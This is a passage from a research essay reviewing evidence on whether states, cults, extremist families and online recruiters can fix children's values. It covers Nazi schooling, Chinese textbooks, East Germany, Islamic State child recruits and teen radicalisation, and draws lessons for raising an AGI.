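Prior prejudice seems to have helped the regime without being essential, since the estimate for towns with no anti-Semitic vote is well above zero. But anti-Semitic parties did not put up candidates everywhere, and Voigtländer and Voth recorded zero votes for them in towns where they did not stand. Some of those towns may have had many anti-Semites who had no such candidate to vote for.

### Schools, radios and missing men

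Voigtländer and Voth also tested whether radio, cinema and the local Nazi party had helped spread anti-Semitism to children. They looked at how many radio subscribers, cinema seats and party members each town had for its size. None of these predicted how much more anti-Semitic people who grew up under the Nazis were than others in the same town, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a large effect. The researchers conclude that schools and youth organisations were probably responsible for most of the indoctrination.

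This is an argument by elimination. Nazi schooling was much the same everywhere, so no towns without it could serve as a comparison, and a twin study would have missed its effect for the same reason. Broadcasts may also have reached children in towns with few radios, because people listened at a neighbour's house or in a public square.

The children's ages are also a problem for the schooling explanation. A child born in 1930 could have had about nine years of Nazi schooling, but one born in 1939 was six when the war ended and had barely started school. If lessons were the main cause, people born early in the decade should be clearly more anti-Semitic than those born late. The main results combine the whole decade, so they do not test this. Voigtländer and Voth reply that children prefer their own group before they reach school age, and that Heck remembered absorbing nationalist teaching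 at five or six.

Germans born in the 1920s spent more years in the Hitler Youth, and their average prejudice was high. Women born in that decade were also more likely than others to be committed anti-Semites, but men were not. Voigtländer and Voth suspect that the most fanatical young men had died, because many of them volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which had especially heavy losses. They support this by showing that fewer men born in the 1920s survived in places with more attacks on synagogues, more deportations and more anti-Semitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*.

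If this is right, the survey understates how well the regime taught these men, just as the LRA's missing captives may hide some of its influence. But the survivors may also have changed their minds at the front, where they saw what the cause had led to.

### What a comparison of birth years can prove

People born in the 1930s differ from other Germans in much more than their schooling. As children they lived through bombing, hunger and often the loss of a father, and millions fled from the east. As teenagers they saw foreign armies occupy the country and blame their parents. Any of this could have left them bitter towards Jews, whatever they were taught at school.

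They were also between 57 and 76 at the time of the survey, and old people may be less embarrassed to say something offensive. But age alone cannot explain the pattern, because people born before 1920 were even older and were less likely to be committed anti-Semites. Few of them were left to survey, though, and people who live to ninety are not typical of their generation.

The 1893 voting results are the best reason to think that teaching mattered. There is no obvious reason why bombs and hunger would have made children more anti-Semitic in towns that had voted for anti-Semitic parties than in other towns, but Nazi ideas might well have. However, the same pattern would appear if parents in those towns had felt free to say at home what they had always thought. The survey is good evidence that growing up in Nazi Germany left some people with a lasting hatred, but much weaker evidence that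 school caused it rather than the family, the youth group or the whole society at once.

The hatred may also have lasted beyond the generation that first learned it. In towns where the 1930s generation had the most committed anti-Semites, people born after 1945, and even after 1975, were more anti-Semitic than the old voting results would predict. Parents may have passed their views on, or these towns may have had something else in common that nobody measured.

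### A new textbook in China

To isolate the effect of schooling, researchers need pupils of about the same age who live under the same government but study different books. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues found such a case in China (*Curriculum and Ideology*, 2017). Between 2004 and 2010, the government introduced a new high-school politics course openly intended to shape pupils' beliefs. Provinces adopted it in different years, and only for pupils just starting high school. Pupils a year ahead kept the old books because their university entrance exam still covered the old material.

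Cantoni and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University who had entered high school between 2006 and 2009. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trust in officials rose from 50 among students who started in 2007 to 56 among those who started in 2008 in a province that switched to the new textbooks in 2008, while it rose from 50 to 52 in a province that kept the old books for both years. Two of the six points would reflect a general change between the years, and the other four would be the estimated effect of the new course. The researchers made this comparison across 29 provinces. The estimate could be wrong if something else changed in each province in the same year as its textbooks, which is possible but unlikely.

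The new course made students trust officials more and believe that bribery was less common. They saw China as more democratic and became more doubtful about unrestrained democracy and free markets. They were also less likely to own shares and bonds, which suggests that some had done more than memorise the answers.

Other lessons failed. The government wanted pupils to have a sense of Chinese identity that included ethnic minorities, but neither their views nor their cooperation with minorities changed significantly. It also wanted them to care more about the environment, but they came to favour environmental protection less. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students saw environmental protection as an obstacle to economic growth, another of the government's goals. Political activity, such as voting, hardly changed, though students in Beijing had few chances to vote.

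This is the best evidence here that lessons themselves can change opinions, since many of the students knew that the Communist Party had political reasons for what it taught and could read other views online. But Peking University admits people who are exceptionally good at learning from textbooks, and they were surveyed only a few years after finishing the course. The changes the course sought were also fairly modest. Coming to trust officials more is a much smaller change than coming to hate a neighbour, and the one lesson about how to regard other ethnic groups had no clear effect, even though it encouraged friendly attitudes.

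### East Germans after the Wall

Germany's division and reunification let researchers follow people after a regime has gone. In *Good-bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) compared East and West Germans' views on how far the state should provide for people who are old, ill or out of work. East Germans wanted the state to do considerably more, and the difference was largest among older people, who had lived longest under communism. The gap narrowed between 1997 and 2002, and the economists calculated that at that pace it would close in 20 to 40 years.

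The gap has closed more slowly than that. In 1997 East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than West Germans to give the state the main responsibility, depending on the question. By 2017 the gap had shrunk by between 4 and 12 points. Most of the change after 2002 came from younger people replacing older ones, while individuals on average hardly moved closer. On care for the sick, the gap was still 9.8 points in 2017 and had fallen by only 1.5 in fifteen years. At that rate it would take another 98 years to close.

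These views are not hatred, and people can hold them for good reasons. Unemployment was higher in the East, which accounts for part of the gap. Many who disliked communism had also left before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, so East Germany would have looked more socialist even if it had persuaded nobody. *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the research, mentions school lessons as one possible cause, but forty years of living with a large state could have had the same effect without them.

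Two newer studies look at schooling itself. *The Gendered Persistence of Authoritarian Indoctrination* (Elsayed, Hilbig and colleagues, 2025) compares East Germans by year of birth. Those born up to 1971 had finished about twelve years of communist schooling when the Wall fell, while those born later had roughly one year less for each year they were younger. In a survey of about 5,000 East Germans from 1989 and 1990, opinions started to change with year of birth at that point, as they should if schooling mattered. Each extra year of school made young people less favourable to capitalism and more opposed to reunification, with estimates of up to about 7 percentage points. West German schooling can't explain this, because nobody in the survey had yet had any.

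More than twenty-five years later, the effect had almost vanished among women but was still there among men. Men with more communist schooling were less likely to call East Germany a dictatorship and more likely to support the far-right party Alternative for Germany. Boys and girls had absorbed the teaching about equally well, so the difference arose later. Elsayed and colleagues suspect that women adapted faster to the new system, since younger East German women increasingly outperformed men in its schools and universities. This explanation is a guess, but the result is a reason not to assume that a strong early effect will be permanent.

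The political scientist Anja Neundorf compared East Germans born on either side of a school-entry cutoff. Children born before 1 June started school a year earlier than those born later in the same year, so some of them had an extra year of socialist education before 1989. In *Teaching Democracy* (2025), she finds that this extra year reduced support for democracy by 5.8 percentage points in surveys running to 2018. But the children who missed that year had a year of democratic schooling instead, so the figure combines the effect of more socialist schooling with the effect of less democratic schooling.

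### Childhood or adult life

People who want to raise an AGI carefully usually assume that early lessons matter most. Grigore Pop-Eleches and Joshua Tucker tested a similar idea in their 2017 book *Communism's Shadow*, which compares attitudes in former communist countries with those elsewhere. According to a Princeton Alumni Weekly article about the book, also titled *Communism's Shadow*, people who had lived longer under communism generally supported democracy less and state welfare more. This was true both in countries whose economies had collapsed in the 1990s and in those that had done fairly well, so the hardships of the transition are unlikely to be the main explanation.

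In a 2018 ZOiS interview, *The effects of living through communism*, Pop-Eleches said that adult life under communism had done much to shape views on democracy, markets and welfare. Adults had jobs, queued for goods and dealt with officials, and may have learned more from this than children did from civics lessons. This fits well with Byrnes's claim that people keep learning from whatever surrounds them.

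Equality between men and women was the exception. People who had lived under communism as teenagers supported it more, while those who had lived under it as adults supported it less. Tucker attributes this to schools, where communist governments came closest to practising the equality they preached. Girls sat in the same classes and took the same exams as boys, while adult women found that men still held the top posts and women still did the housework.

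The East German studies do show that schooling affected views about capitalism and democracy, so the adult years cannot fully explain those views. The findings differ partly because Elsayed and colleagues compare teenagers who had slightly more or less school, whereas Pop-Eleches and Tucker compare whole lifetimes, in which adult years greatly outnumber school years. A year of teaching might have an effect but matter less than thirty years at work.

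### Measuring indoctrination in many countries

Governments indoctrinate children in very different ways, and Germany and China are only two examples. Neundorf and colleagues asked 760 experts to describe schools and media in 160 countries from 1945 to 2021. They separate a government's capacity to indoctrinate from the content it teaches. Capacity depends on factors such as central control of the curriculum, control over teachers and the time schools give to politics. A democracy can have high capacity and use it to teach tolerance, while a dictator with little control over teachers may have a hateful curriculum that few children are properly taught.

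The ratings are based on the assumption that stricter control makes indoctrination more effective. To find out whether indoctrination works, Neundorf has matched 760,000 survey respondents in 106 countries to the ratings for their country's schools when they were between 5 and 15. Because curricula changed at different times in different places, this can separate the effect of an anti-democratic education from the effect of having less of a democratic one. However, the people compared also lived through different wars, recessions and governments.

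Governments decide the content of education, so more of it does not necessarily make people support democracy. Österman and Robinson (2022), in *Educating Democrats or Autocrats*, therefore call education's effect on support for democracy "regime-conditional".

Behavior is harder to interpret than opinion. Between 1950 and 2019, autocracies with formal indoctrination policies had less mass protest than other autocracies, especially protest for democracy. Their citizens may have come to support the regime, or they may have learned in school that complaining was dangerous. A government that can run every classroom is probably also good at policing the streets, so we can't tell from protest figures whether citizens shared the regime's values or only obeyed it.

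Even surveys may pick up changes that do not last. In *Democratic Expeditions*, Neundorf describes three-minute civic education videos that shifted attitudes in 33 countries for at least ten days. It is encouraging that such brief teaching has any effect, but if three minutes can change an answer on a questionnaire, that answer is not much evidence of a change in character. This makes the fifty-year gap in the German survey more important.

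### Ukrainian children under Russian control

The largest current attempt to change children's loyalties by force is probably in Russia and the parts of Ukraine it occupies. Ukraine's government has identified more than 19,500 children whom Russia has deported or forcibly moved, and only a small fraction have returned. Russia says it was protecting them from the fighting. In March 2023 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for President Vladimir Putin and his children's rights commissioner, Maria Lvova-Belova, over the unlawful deportation of children.

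In September 2025, Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab reported that Russia had taken Ukrainian children to at least 210 places, including summer camps, schools and military bases. The researchers found evidence of re-education at 130 of these and of military training at 39. These counts don't measure how many children took part or for how long.

Far more children, perhaps 1.6 million by Ukrainian estimates, have stayed at home in occupied areas and go to schools that follow the Russian curriculum. That curriculum has changed since the invasion. Russia.Post, an online journal about Russian affairs, reports that schools nationwide taught a lesson on the official view of the war within days of its start, then added weekly flag-raising, the anthem and classes called "Conversations about Important Things", which are optional on paper but compulsory in practice. In September 2025 schools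 added a compulsory subject on Russia's "spiritual and moral culture", with stories about soldiers fighting in Ukraine. SWP (2025), a foreign-policy institute in Berlin, sees such measures as a return to basic features of the Soviet system.

No one yet knows what all this has done to the children's values. A child in an occupied town who tells a stranger what he thinks of Russia may put his parents at risk, so a survey there would mostly measure caution. Children who have returned home can speak freely, but many had relatives who went to great lengths to fetch them, and such families are probably the least likely to have let a child forget Ukraine. The best-known comparative ratings of school indoctrination stop in 2021, including those that *Indoktrination in Russland* (Nazrullaeva, Northmore-Ball and colleagues, 2024) uses to trace Russian schooling since the Second World War.

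There is reason to doubt that the effort is working well. Alava (2025), who studies patriotic education inside Russia, writes of its "apparent ineffectiveness". She finds that the programmes focus more on looking patriotic than on any well-defined content, and that generous budgets have attracted people mainly interested in the money. The ideology is also vague. It centres on loyalty to the Russian state and leaves much of the rest open, whereas the Nazis gave children a specific enemy. But a programme that bores a teenager in Moscow could still affect a frightened eight-year-old in a camp far from home.

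The children will have had different experiences. A twelve-year-old in occupied Melitopol goes home to parents who may speak Ukrainian and tell him that the teacher is lying. A baby whom officials placed with a Russian family has no one to tell her that and may not know she was born in Ukraine. Her case is much closer to being raised by a group from birth. If she grows up loyal to Russia, that will show only that children come to love the country they grow up in, which is widely accepted. Her case would be evidence that regimes can teach hatred only if she grew up hating Ukrainians.

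### When state teaching takes hold

Official lessons last best when people at home agree with them. In an earlier working paper, *(Re-) Shaping Hatred*, Voigtländer and Voth (2012) found that growing up under the Nazis had much less effect in areas where left-wing parties had once had substantial support, even though the regime had banned those parties and jailed many of their members. Parents there may have contradicted the teacher, or at least failed to back him up.

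Shutting out other views also helps a regime indoctrinate children. In 1972 East Germany agreed to make it easier for West Germans to visit, but the rules varied by district. Stegmann (2018), in *The Effects of Across-Regime Interpersonal Contact on the Support for Authoritarian Regimes*, compared districts and found that those with fewer restrictions had more visitors and, in 1989, more protest. Visiting relatives could weaken what schools had taught. Isolation is not always necessary, since the Peking University students had the internet, but they were learning something mild that many people around them already accepted. A state that wanted to teach something most people would find repellent would have more need to control what else children heard from relatives, foreign broadcasts and chatbots, whose output governments now regulate.

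Children also seem to believe lessons that match what they see. Communist schools had some success teaching equality between the sexes while girls were treated equally in class. Chinese textbooks failed to make students care about the environment while the country was plainly putting growth first. This tendency would have helped the Nazis, because a child who was taught that Jews were inferior could watch the police treat them that way.

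Finally, much depends on what happens after the regime falls. The 2012 working paper also compared the zones that the Allies occupied after the war. Anti-Semitism around the year 2000 was lowest in the former British and Soviet zones and highest in the American and French ones, even after allowing for how each area had voted before 1933. The Americans had investigated ordinary party members, affecting a quarter of the people in their zone, and often punished minor offenders before important ones. German support for denazification there fell from 57 percent in 1946 to 17 percent in 1949. The British concentrated on powerful Nazis and caused less resentment. Denazification may therefore have worked better where Germans thought it was fair, but the zones also differed in other ways, such as religion and how rural they were, which could explain the results instead.

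## Children of cults and extremist families, and teenagers recruited online

Children born into a cult, or to parents who had moved to Islamic State's territory, often had nobody to contradict what they were taught, whereas a pupil in Nazi Germany could still hear other views at home. If near-total control over a child is enough to fix its values, the effect should be clearest in these children. Teenagers recruited online are almost the opposite case, because recruiters have to compete with parents who have already spent fifteen years raising them.

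### The boys of Islamic State

Islamic State, the jihadist group that ruled much of Iraq and Syria from 2014, wanted a second generation of fighters and called its boys "cubs of the caliphate". *From Cubs to Lions* (Horgan, Taylor and colleagues, 2017) describes six stages in turning a child into a member.

1. **Seduction.** Children meet the group's ideas and members through propaganda, friends and public events.
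2. **Schooling.** Teachers loyal to the group instruct them every day.
3. **Selection.** Recruiters pick out children with aptitude and groom them for particular roles.
4. **Subjugation.** Trainers separate them from their families, put them in uniform and brutalise them, and the shared hardship binds them together.
5. **Specialization.** They train for a particular job.
6. **Stationing.** Commanders give them a post, and some go on to recruit other children.

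Horgan and colleagues compare this with how an apprentice learns a trade, by doing small jobs beside experienced people and gradually taking on bigger ones. The comparison explains how a boy acquires skills and rank, but not whether he would still want to fight if the group disappeared. At the third stage, recruiters chose the promising boys, so those who finished the training were not typical of those who started school. Much of the material available during the war was also the group's own propaganda, which showed only boys it was proud of.

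The group reached children through its way of governing as well as through violence, according to *Cubs in the Lions' Den*, a report by ICSR, a radicalisation research centre in London. It worked around closed schools and a shortage of teachers partly by using educational apps, one of which taught the Arabic alphabet with words such as "tank" and "rocket". Parents who wanted their children to learn to read may have had no other school to send them to.

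*Holding ISIL Accountable* (2024), from ICCT, a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague, sorts the boys into sons of local members, sons of foreign fighters, and local boys who joined even though their families opposed the group. The last category shows that parents' disapproval was not always enough to protect a child. ICCT also considers older boys to have been at greater risk of deep indoctrination, which fits the evidence from the Lord's Resistance Army, where teenagers were the most likely to have wanted to stay. If ICCT is right, the babies and toddlers of foreign fighters may have absorbed the least, even though they were under the most complete control.

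### What became of the children who came home

As Islamic State lost ground, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the American military academy, warned that these boys could become a "persistent, transgenerational capability" for the group. By 2020 a single Syrian camp, Al-Hol, held about 49,000 women and children, according to Weine, Brahmbatt and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Review to Inform the Rehabilitation and Reintegration of Child Returnees*. Governments wanted to know whether such children could settle back into ordinary life. To advise them, Weine and colleagues drew on 31 earlier reviews and studies of other children, including refugees, gang members and victims of maltreatment and sex trafficking.

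Studies of the children themselves have mostly been small and focused on mental health. France estimated that about 500 minors had been born in the war zone or taken there by their parents. *Under-Age Children Returning From Jihadist Group Operation Areas* describes the first 75 to pass through the French support system from May 2017, about three-quarters of whom saw the same psychiatric team. The doctors often had only fragments of a child's history, so they could not easily link symptoms to events in Syria. In Turkey, *Psychiatric evaluation of children and adolescents' victims of the ISIS* (Uzun, Ferahkaya and colleagues, 2023) assessed 31 children whose parents had joined the group, using standard diagnoses and questionnaires on anxiety and depression. As in Uganda, recovery from such conditions would not show that a child's values had changed.

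Mohammed and Neuner (2022), in *Putative juvenile terrorists*, came closer to studying committed recruits by interviewing 59 adolescents and young adults in prison for terrorism. They asked about trauma, mental health and what the prisoners expected on going home. But prisoners have good reason to sound harmless, and the study included only recruits whom the authorities had caught.

The most encouraging figures come from Human Rights Watch, which in 2022 reported on about a hundred children who had returned to seven countries. In its survey of adults who knew them, 89 percent said the child was adjusting very well or quite well, and 73 percent said the same about school. Human Rights Watch campaigns for governments to bring these children home, and families whose children were struggling may have been less willing to answer. Even so, such answers would be unlikely if most of the children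 were openly hostile to the people around them.

As with the LRA's former captives, it is hard to tell whether these children never absorbed the group's values or gave them up after coming home. It is harder still when governments separate them from their parents, because other people then raise them. About 76 Dutch children had come back by spring 2024, according to *Growing up with Radicalized Parents*. The Dutch authorities detain the parents on arrival, and only breastfed babies under nine months stay with their mothers. The other children spend three months under observation in a care facility and then go to relatives if possible.

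Nobody can yet say what these children will be like as adults. A girl born in Raqqa in 2015 was only eleven in 2026. The Dutch researchers sought advice on how to treat the returnees from people who were children during the Second World War and whose parents had belonged to the Dutch Nazi party or the SS. Older returnees are starting to appear in police records. In September 2025 France arrested and charged a 24-year-old woman after Turkey expelled her. Her jihadist parents had both died in Syria. Prosecutors acted on statements about her jihadist background, which do not prove what she now believes.

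### Born into a closed religion

New religious movements offer a longer test of upbringing, because children born into them in the 1970s are now middle-aged. Their parents chose the movement, presumably because something in it suited them, so the children are a better test of upbringing than the parents are.

The sociologist Amanda van Eck Duymaer van Twist compared several of these groups in *Perfect Children* (2015). Their founders saw the outside world as corrupt and expected children who had never known it to turn out better than the converts. The Unification Church, the Korean movement whose members outsiders call Moonies, taught that children of marriages its leader had blessed were free of original sin. To keep such children pure, some movements ran their own schools and communal homes and allowed little contact with outsiders. Many of the children left anyway when they were old enough,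 and the movements that survived generally had to become less strict to keep the rest.

Some left because of what adults had done to them. The Hare Krishna movement sent young children to boarding schools, where staff beat and sexually abused many of them, as the movement's own journal acknowledged in 1998. In the Children of God, the leader chose a boy named Ricky Rodriguez as a future prophet. The boy's carers recorded his early childhood, including sexual abuse, in a book that other members used as a guide to raising their own children. Though his upbringing was probably planned more closely than most, Rodriguez came to hate the group and left it as a young man. In 2005 he killed one of the women who had helped to raise him, then killed himself. The group's failure to make him loyal did not make him safe, and someone who tried and failed to instil harmful values in an AGI might likewise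 end up with one that was neither obedient nor kind.

Membership figures are available for larger and more settled religions. They show only how often people stay in the religion they were raised in, and neither of the two groups below is violent. In 2014 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that 34 percent of Americans raised as Jehovah's Witnesses still called themselves Witnesses, down from 37 percent in 2007. The 2014 figure was 59 percent for people raised Catholic and 77 percent for people raised Muslim. About two-thirds of adult Witnesses were converts, so the religion was maintaining its membership largely by recruiting outsiders.

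The Amish, who live apart from modern society in farming communities, keep about 85 percent of their children as members. Both religions are strict, expect a great deal of the young, and shun members who leave after baptism. So strictness alone cannot explain why the Amish keep more than twice as large a share as the other religion.

The children's surroundings probably explain much of the difference. Witness parents discourage close friendships with outsiders, but their children usually attend ordinary schools and live among people who believe other things. Amish children speak a German dialect at home, leave school at about fourteen, and grow up expecting to work and marry among the Amish. Differences between Amish churches support this explanation. *An Amish Paradox* (2010), by Charles Hurst and David McConnell, reported that some of the stricter churches in Ohio kept over 90 percent of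 their children, while the New Order Amish, who are more open to the outside world, kept roughly 60 percent.

None of these figures measures belief. Someone with eight years of schooling, whose parents and customers are all Amish, would lose a great deal by leaving, whatever he thought about God. Former Witnesses describe people who attend meetings only to avoid losing their families as "physically in, mentally out". The two rates also use different definitions, since Pew asked people what they called themselves and researchers on the Amish mostly count who joins the church. The Amish have also been losing their most restless members for three centuries, so if restlessness is partly heritable, those who remain may be less likely to leave.

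### Derek Black and the family business

R. Derek Black was brought up in the white nationalist movement, whose members expected Black to lead them one day. Black's father, Don, had led a branch of the Ku Klux Klan and in 1995 founded Stormfront, for years the largest white nationalist website. David Duke, the best-known Klan leader of his time, was Black's godfather. Black was home-schooled and ran Stormfront's children's page from about the age of ten. At nineteen, Black won election to a local Republican committee, but the party refused to seat Black.

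In 2010 Black went to New College of Florida, a small liberal college, and told nobody there about any of this. Another student found out and posted it on the college's online forum the next spring. Many students shunned Black, but Matthew Stevenson, an Orthodox Jew, invited Black to his weekly Sabbath dinner, and Black kept coming for about two years. The guests mostly avoided the subject, but another student, Allison Gornik, went through Black's claims about race, crime and intelligence one at a time and found studies that contradicted them. Black was also studying medieval history, and learned that medieval Europeans did not think of themselves as a superior white race. In July 2013 Black publicly renounced white nationalism in a letter to the Southern Poverty Law Center, which had tracked the family for years.

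People usually credit kindness for this change, but Black has said that the anger on campus mattered too, because without it there would have been no reason to examine the beliefs at all. Part of the upbringing may also have helped. By Black's account, the family did not see itself as hateful and treated its ideology as a matter of fact that anyone could defend by argument. Someone raised to believe that can change sides after learning that the facts are wrong, much as some of Kony's captives left when they stopped believing he would win. It would be harder to argue someone out of a plain wish to hurt people.

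Black's parents controlled school, friends and reading for most of two decades. Black's white nationalist beliefs lasted through those years, including several when Black was old enough to read whatever was on the internet, and for about three years outside the parents' control. Black gave up the beliefs only when living among people whose good opinion was worth having and who thought white nationalism was contemptible.

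Accounts like Black's are a badly biased sample. Suppose thirty of a hundred children raised in extremist families leave, and three of them write memoirs. If none of the seventy who stay writes one, every memoir will describe an escape, and a reader might conclude that children always reject such upbringings. Newspapers also cover the few who commit murder. People who keep their parents' views, marry someone who shares them and never attack anyone rarely appear in either. Those who leave also explain themselves to new friends and readers, who prefer some explanations to others. We can learn from their accounts how people leave, but not how many do.

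Counting every child in a family avoids this problem, though one family proves little. Fred Phelps founded Westboro Baptist Church, a Kansas church that pickets soldiers' funerals with anti-gay placards. Four of his thirteen children left the church. The nine who stayed shared his genes as well as hearing his sermons, so upbringing alone may not explain why they stayed. His granddaughter Megan Phelps-Roper ran the church's Twitter account until she left in 2012, aged 26. She had begun to doubt the church's teaching after strangers she argued with online pointed out contradictions in it.

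### Teenagers in terrorism cases

More often, officials worry about strangers online who undo an ordinary upbringing. Police in the European Union arrested 486 people for terrorism-related offences in 2025, according to Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026). Of the 463 whose age Europol knew, 130, or 28 percent, were 18 or younger. In jihadist cases the share was about a third. The youngest person arrested was a 12-year-old linked to right-wing terrorism. Cook (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *A third of terror suspects arrested in the EU last year*, that about a third of all those arrested were under 18. That is a little high, and Europol's count also includes 18-year-olds. The published totals don't show whether the number of young people arrested is rising, because the 2024 figure of 133 covers everyone aged 12 to 20, according to Security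 Management's *One-Third of People Arrested for Terror-Related Offenses in the EU*.

In the year to June 2021, British police arrested 24 children under 18 for terrorism-related activity, then a record. The Home Office's *Operation of police powers under the Terrorism Act 2000 and subsequent legislation* (2026) gives 46 for the year to June 2026, the second-highest figure since records began in 2001. The highest was 54, in the year to September 2025. Such small numbers fluctuate, and the Home Office counted only 40 for the calendar year 2025, which shares nine months with that period. Excluding the thousands of mostly older people arrested for supporting the banned group Palestine Action, minors made up 15 percent of terrorism-related arrests in 2025, compared with 16 percent in 2024.

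Some of those arrested may not be convicted, and many of these cases concern propaganda or threats rather than attacks. Europol believes adult men carried out all nine completed jihadist attacks in 2025, although teenage boys had plotted some of the attacks that police stopped. Police may also be watching teenagers more closely than they used to. Still, the figures show that some people form violent allegiances very young, even in countries where no armed group controls the schools.

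### Who recruits them

The recruiters are often other teenagers. The EU's counter-terrorism coordinator, Bartjan Wegter, told Cook that the newest networks are "often driven by young people, for young people". Europol describes one of them, known as the Com, as a shifting collection of online groups with no single ideology, whose members groom and blackmail children, break into computers or encourage one another to commit stabbings and arson. Members often want status and recognition. In Finland in 2025, a 16-year-old who stabbed three girls at his school had allegedly shared a manifesto saying he wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting", filmed the attack, and asked people online to save the video for him. This fits Judith Rich Harris's view that children take their character from their peers, although these peers live all over the world and parents never meet them.

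Europol reports that extremists copy rankings, challenges and rewards from video games, which gives recruits a way to measure the group's approval. A court in Belgium convicted the leader of a neo-Nazi group who kept lists ranking members by the actions they had carried out. *Europol Coordinates Operation against Terrorist Content Online Targeting Minors*, a Europol announcement carried in Albanian Daily News, describes propaganda for the very young that calls boys "warriors" and the "hope" of society. It also describes propaganda that uses pictures of wounded or dead children, first to make the viewer identify with the victims and then to encourage him to avenge them. These pictures depend on the viewer's sympathy, so they would presumably have less effect on a boy whose parents had raised him not to care about suffering strangers.

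It is less clear how many of these teenagers come to believe in a cause. Europol says they often have only a superficial understanding of any ideology. Italian police arrested a 15-year-old who was suspected of belonging to a Satanist neo-Nazi group and also had Islamic State videos, although the two movements are violently opposed. A boy like this is probably drawn to violence and to others who like it, and either attraction could have come before the propaganda.

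Sometimes there is hardly a recruiter at all. Europol says that a man who killed a 14-year-old in Austria in February 2025 radicalised himself online, quickly and without guidance from anyone. Other people made what he watched, and a company's software probably helped to show it to him, but nobody needed to decide that he should become a killer. Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, touched on the same problem in October 2026 when he spoke of what algorithms are feeding "teenagers in their bedrooms". Anadolu's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief* reports that MI5 had recently investigated a 13-year-old right-wing extremist. Farah Pandith, an expert on extremism, complained in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5's Warning on a 'New Era' of Security Threats* (2026) that McCallum had understated what algorithms do.

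Pandith may be right, but the research can't yet settle it. Wolfowicz et al. (2022) reviewed studies of how media affect radicalization, and only 4 of the 53 were experiments. The others only observed people, and a teenager who already hates a minority will both watch more hateful videos and get more of them recommended.

### How much parents and friends matter

An earlier review, *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (2021), by the criminologist Michael Wolfowicz and colleagues, combined the results of many studies to estimate how strongly different circumstances are associated with radical behaviour. Radical behaviour includes terrorism and lesser crimes with a political motive. The review measures each link as a correlation from −1 to 1, where 0 means no link.

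| Circumstance | Correlation with radical behaviour | 95% interval | People studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involved parents | −0.06 | −0.08 to −0.03 | 13,069 |
| Attachment to school | −0.11 | −0.12 to −0.09 | 13,069 |
| Experience of abuse | 0.07 | 0.05 to 0.09 | 10,975 |
| Experience of bullying | 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.05 | 10,851 |
| Religious upbringing | 0.01 | −0.04 to 0.05 | 2,387 |

A correlation of −0.06 means that parents' involvement accounts for less than half of one percent of the differences between people. When behaviour is rare, though, a correlation can be this small even if the rates in two groups differ substantially. Suppose half of all teenagers have involved parents, and one teenager in fifty does something radical. A correlation of −0.06 would then mean a rate of about 1.2 percent among those with involved parents and 2.8 percent among the others, more than twice as high.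 If one in ten did something radical, the rates would be 8.2 and 11.8 percent. In both cases, the great majority of teenagers with uninvolved parents would do nothing radical.

These findings are correlations and don't establish cause. A boy who spends his nights in a neo-Nazi chat group may shut his parents out, and they will then look uninvolved because he is radical. The same doubt applies to friends. According to the review, the largest estimates are for psychological traits and the familiar causes of ordinary crime, which criminologists usually take to include delinquent friends. But violent boys seek each other out, so a boy's delinquent friends may be partly a result of his violence.

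*Is radicalization a family issue?*, a systematic review of research on families, found that people with extremist relatives were more likely to be radicalized, and people committed to their families were less likely to be. It found no evidence of a link between radicalization and violence in the home. Families therefore seem to pass on extremism more through their views than through violence, although relatives also share genes and often a neighbourhood, which could explain some of the similarity.

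Teenagers also look outside the family for an identity, which makes them easier for jihadists to recruit, according to *The Role of the Family in Preventing the Transformation of Western Youngsters* (2018). In February 2015, three London schoolgirls aged 15 and 16 flew to Turkey and crossed into Syria to join Islamic State. A school friend had gone two months before. Police had spoken to the girls about her and given them letters for their parents, which the girls hid. The families learned of the letters only after the girls had left, and publicly pleaded with them to come home.

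Arrest figures don't record what the parents wanted, so nobody knows how many cases are like this one. British police seem to think many parents would stop their children if they knew. Counter Terrorism Policing's *New stats reveal the number of children arrested for terrorism offences* responded to the 2021 record by urging parents, friends and relatives to help.

### Raisers nobody chose

Deciding who should raise an AGI does not determine who will shape its values, though plans for raising one generally start with that decision and assume it does. The schoolgirls' parents were supposed to raise them, but other people influenced them too. An AGI that worked for the public would talk to far more strangers than any teenager does, and some would try to corrupt it. It might also learn from other AI systems, its nearest equivalent to school friends.

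The Amish keep their children away from outsiders by staying apart for life. Developers could isolate an AGI in the same way, but it would be of little use if it never met anyone. If its good values depended on isolation, they would be most at risk when it started work. Black's hateful values did not outlast college, and good values might not survive contact with outsiders any better.

There are also grounds for optimism. Millions of teenagers in Britain use the internet, and police arrest a few dozen a year for terrorism, so most ordinary upbringings evidently withstand what strangers say online. A developer could also introduce an AGI to hostile people gradually, while it still had little power, and see how it responded. As long as the AGI runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can record every conversation, whereas the schoolgirls' parents did not see the letters.

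## Whether AI models take on the values and faults of their trainers

Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so nobody can raise one and see how it turns out. The nearest evidence comes from large language models. Companies select the material they train these models on, and researchers can test the models afterwards.

A language model is a poor substitute for a child. Its developers build in no human-like drives, so it has no inborn wish for a parent's approval and no inborn distress at another's pain. It learns largely by predicting text, in a long first stage called pretraining. In post-training, developers teach it to answer as a helpful assistant, using example conversations and rewards for the answers people prefer. Post-training is the closest thing to an upbringing, but by then the model has processed more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Post-training also seems to make models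 less like people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares models with people in psychology experiments. Models with only pretraining behaved more like people with each generation, but post-training reduced the resemblance more in newer generations than in older ones.

However, models are much easier to experiment on than children. Identical copies of a model start out the same and do not choose who influences them, so the selection effects that complicate research on child soldiers do not arise.

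### Leanings by country and company

If models take on their makers' values, models from different countries should disagree about politics. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* with 19 models from eight countries. They asked the models, in the six official UN languages, to describe 3,991 political figures. They then showed each description to the model that wrote it, in a new conversation, and asked what the writer probably thought of the person. The first request didn't reveal that the answer would be checked for opinions, so it resembled ordinary use.

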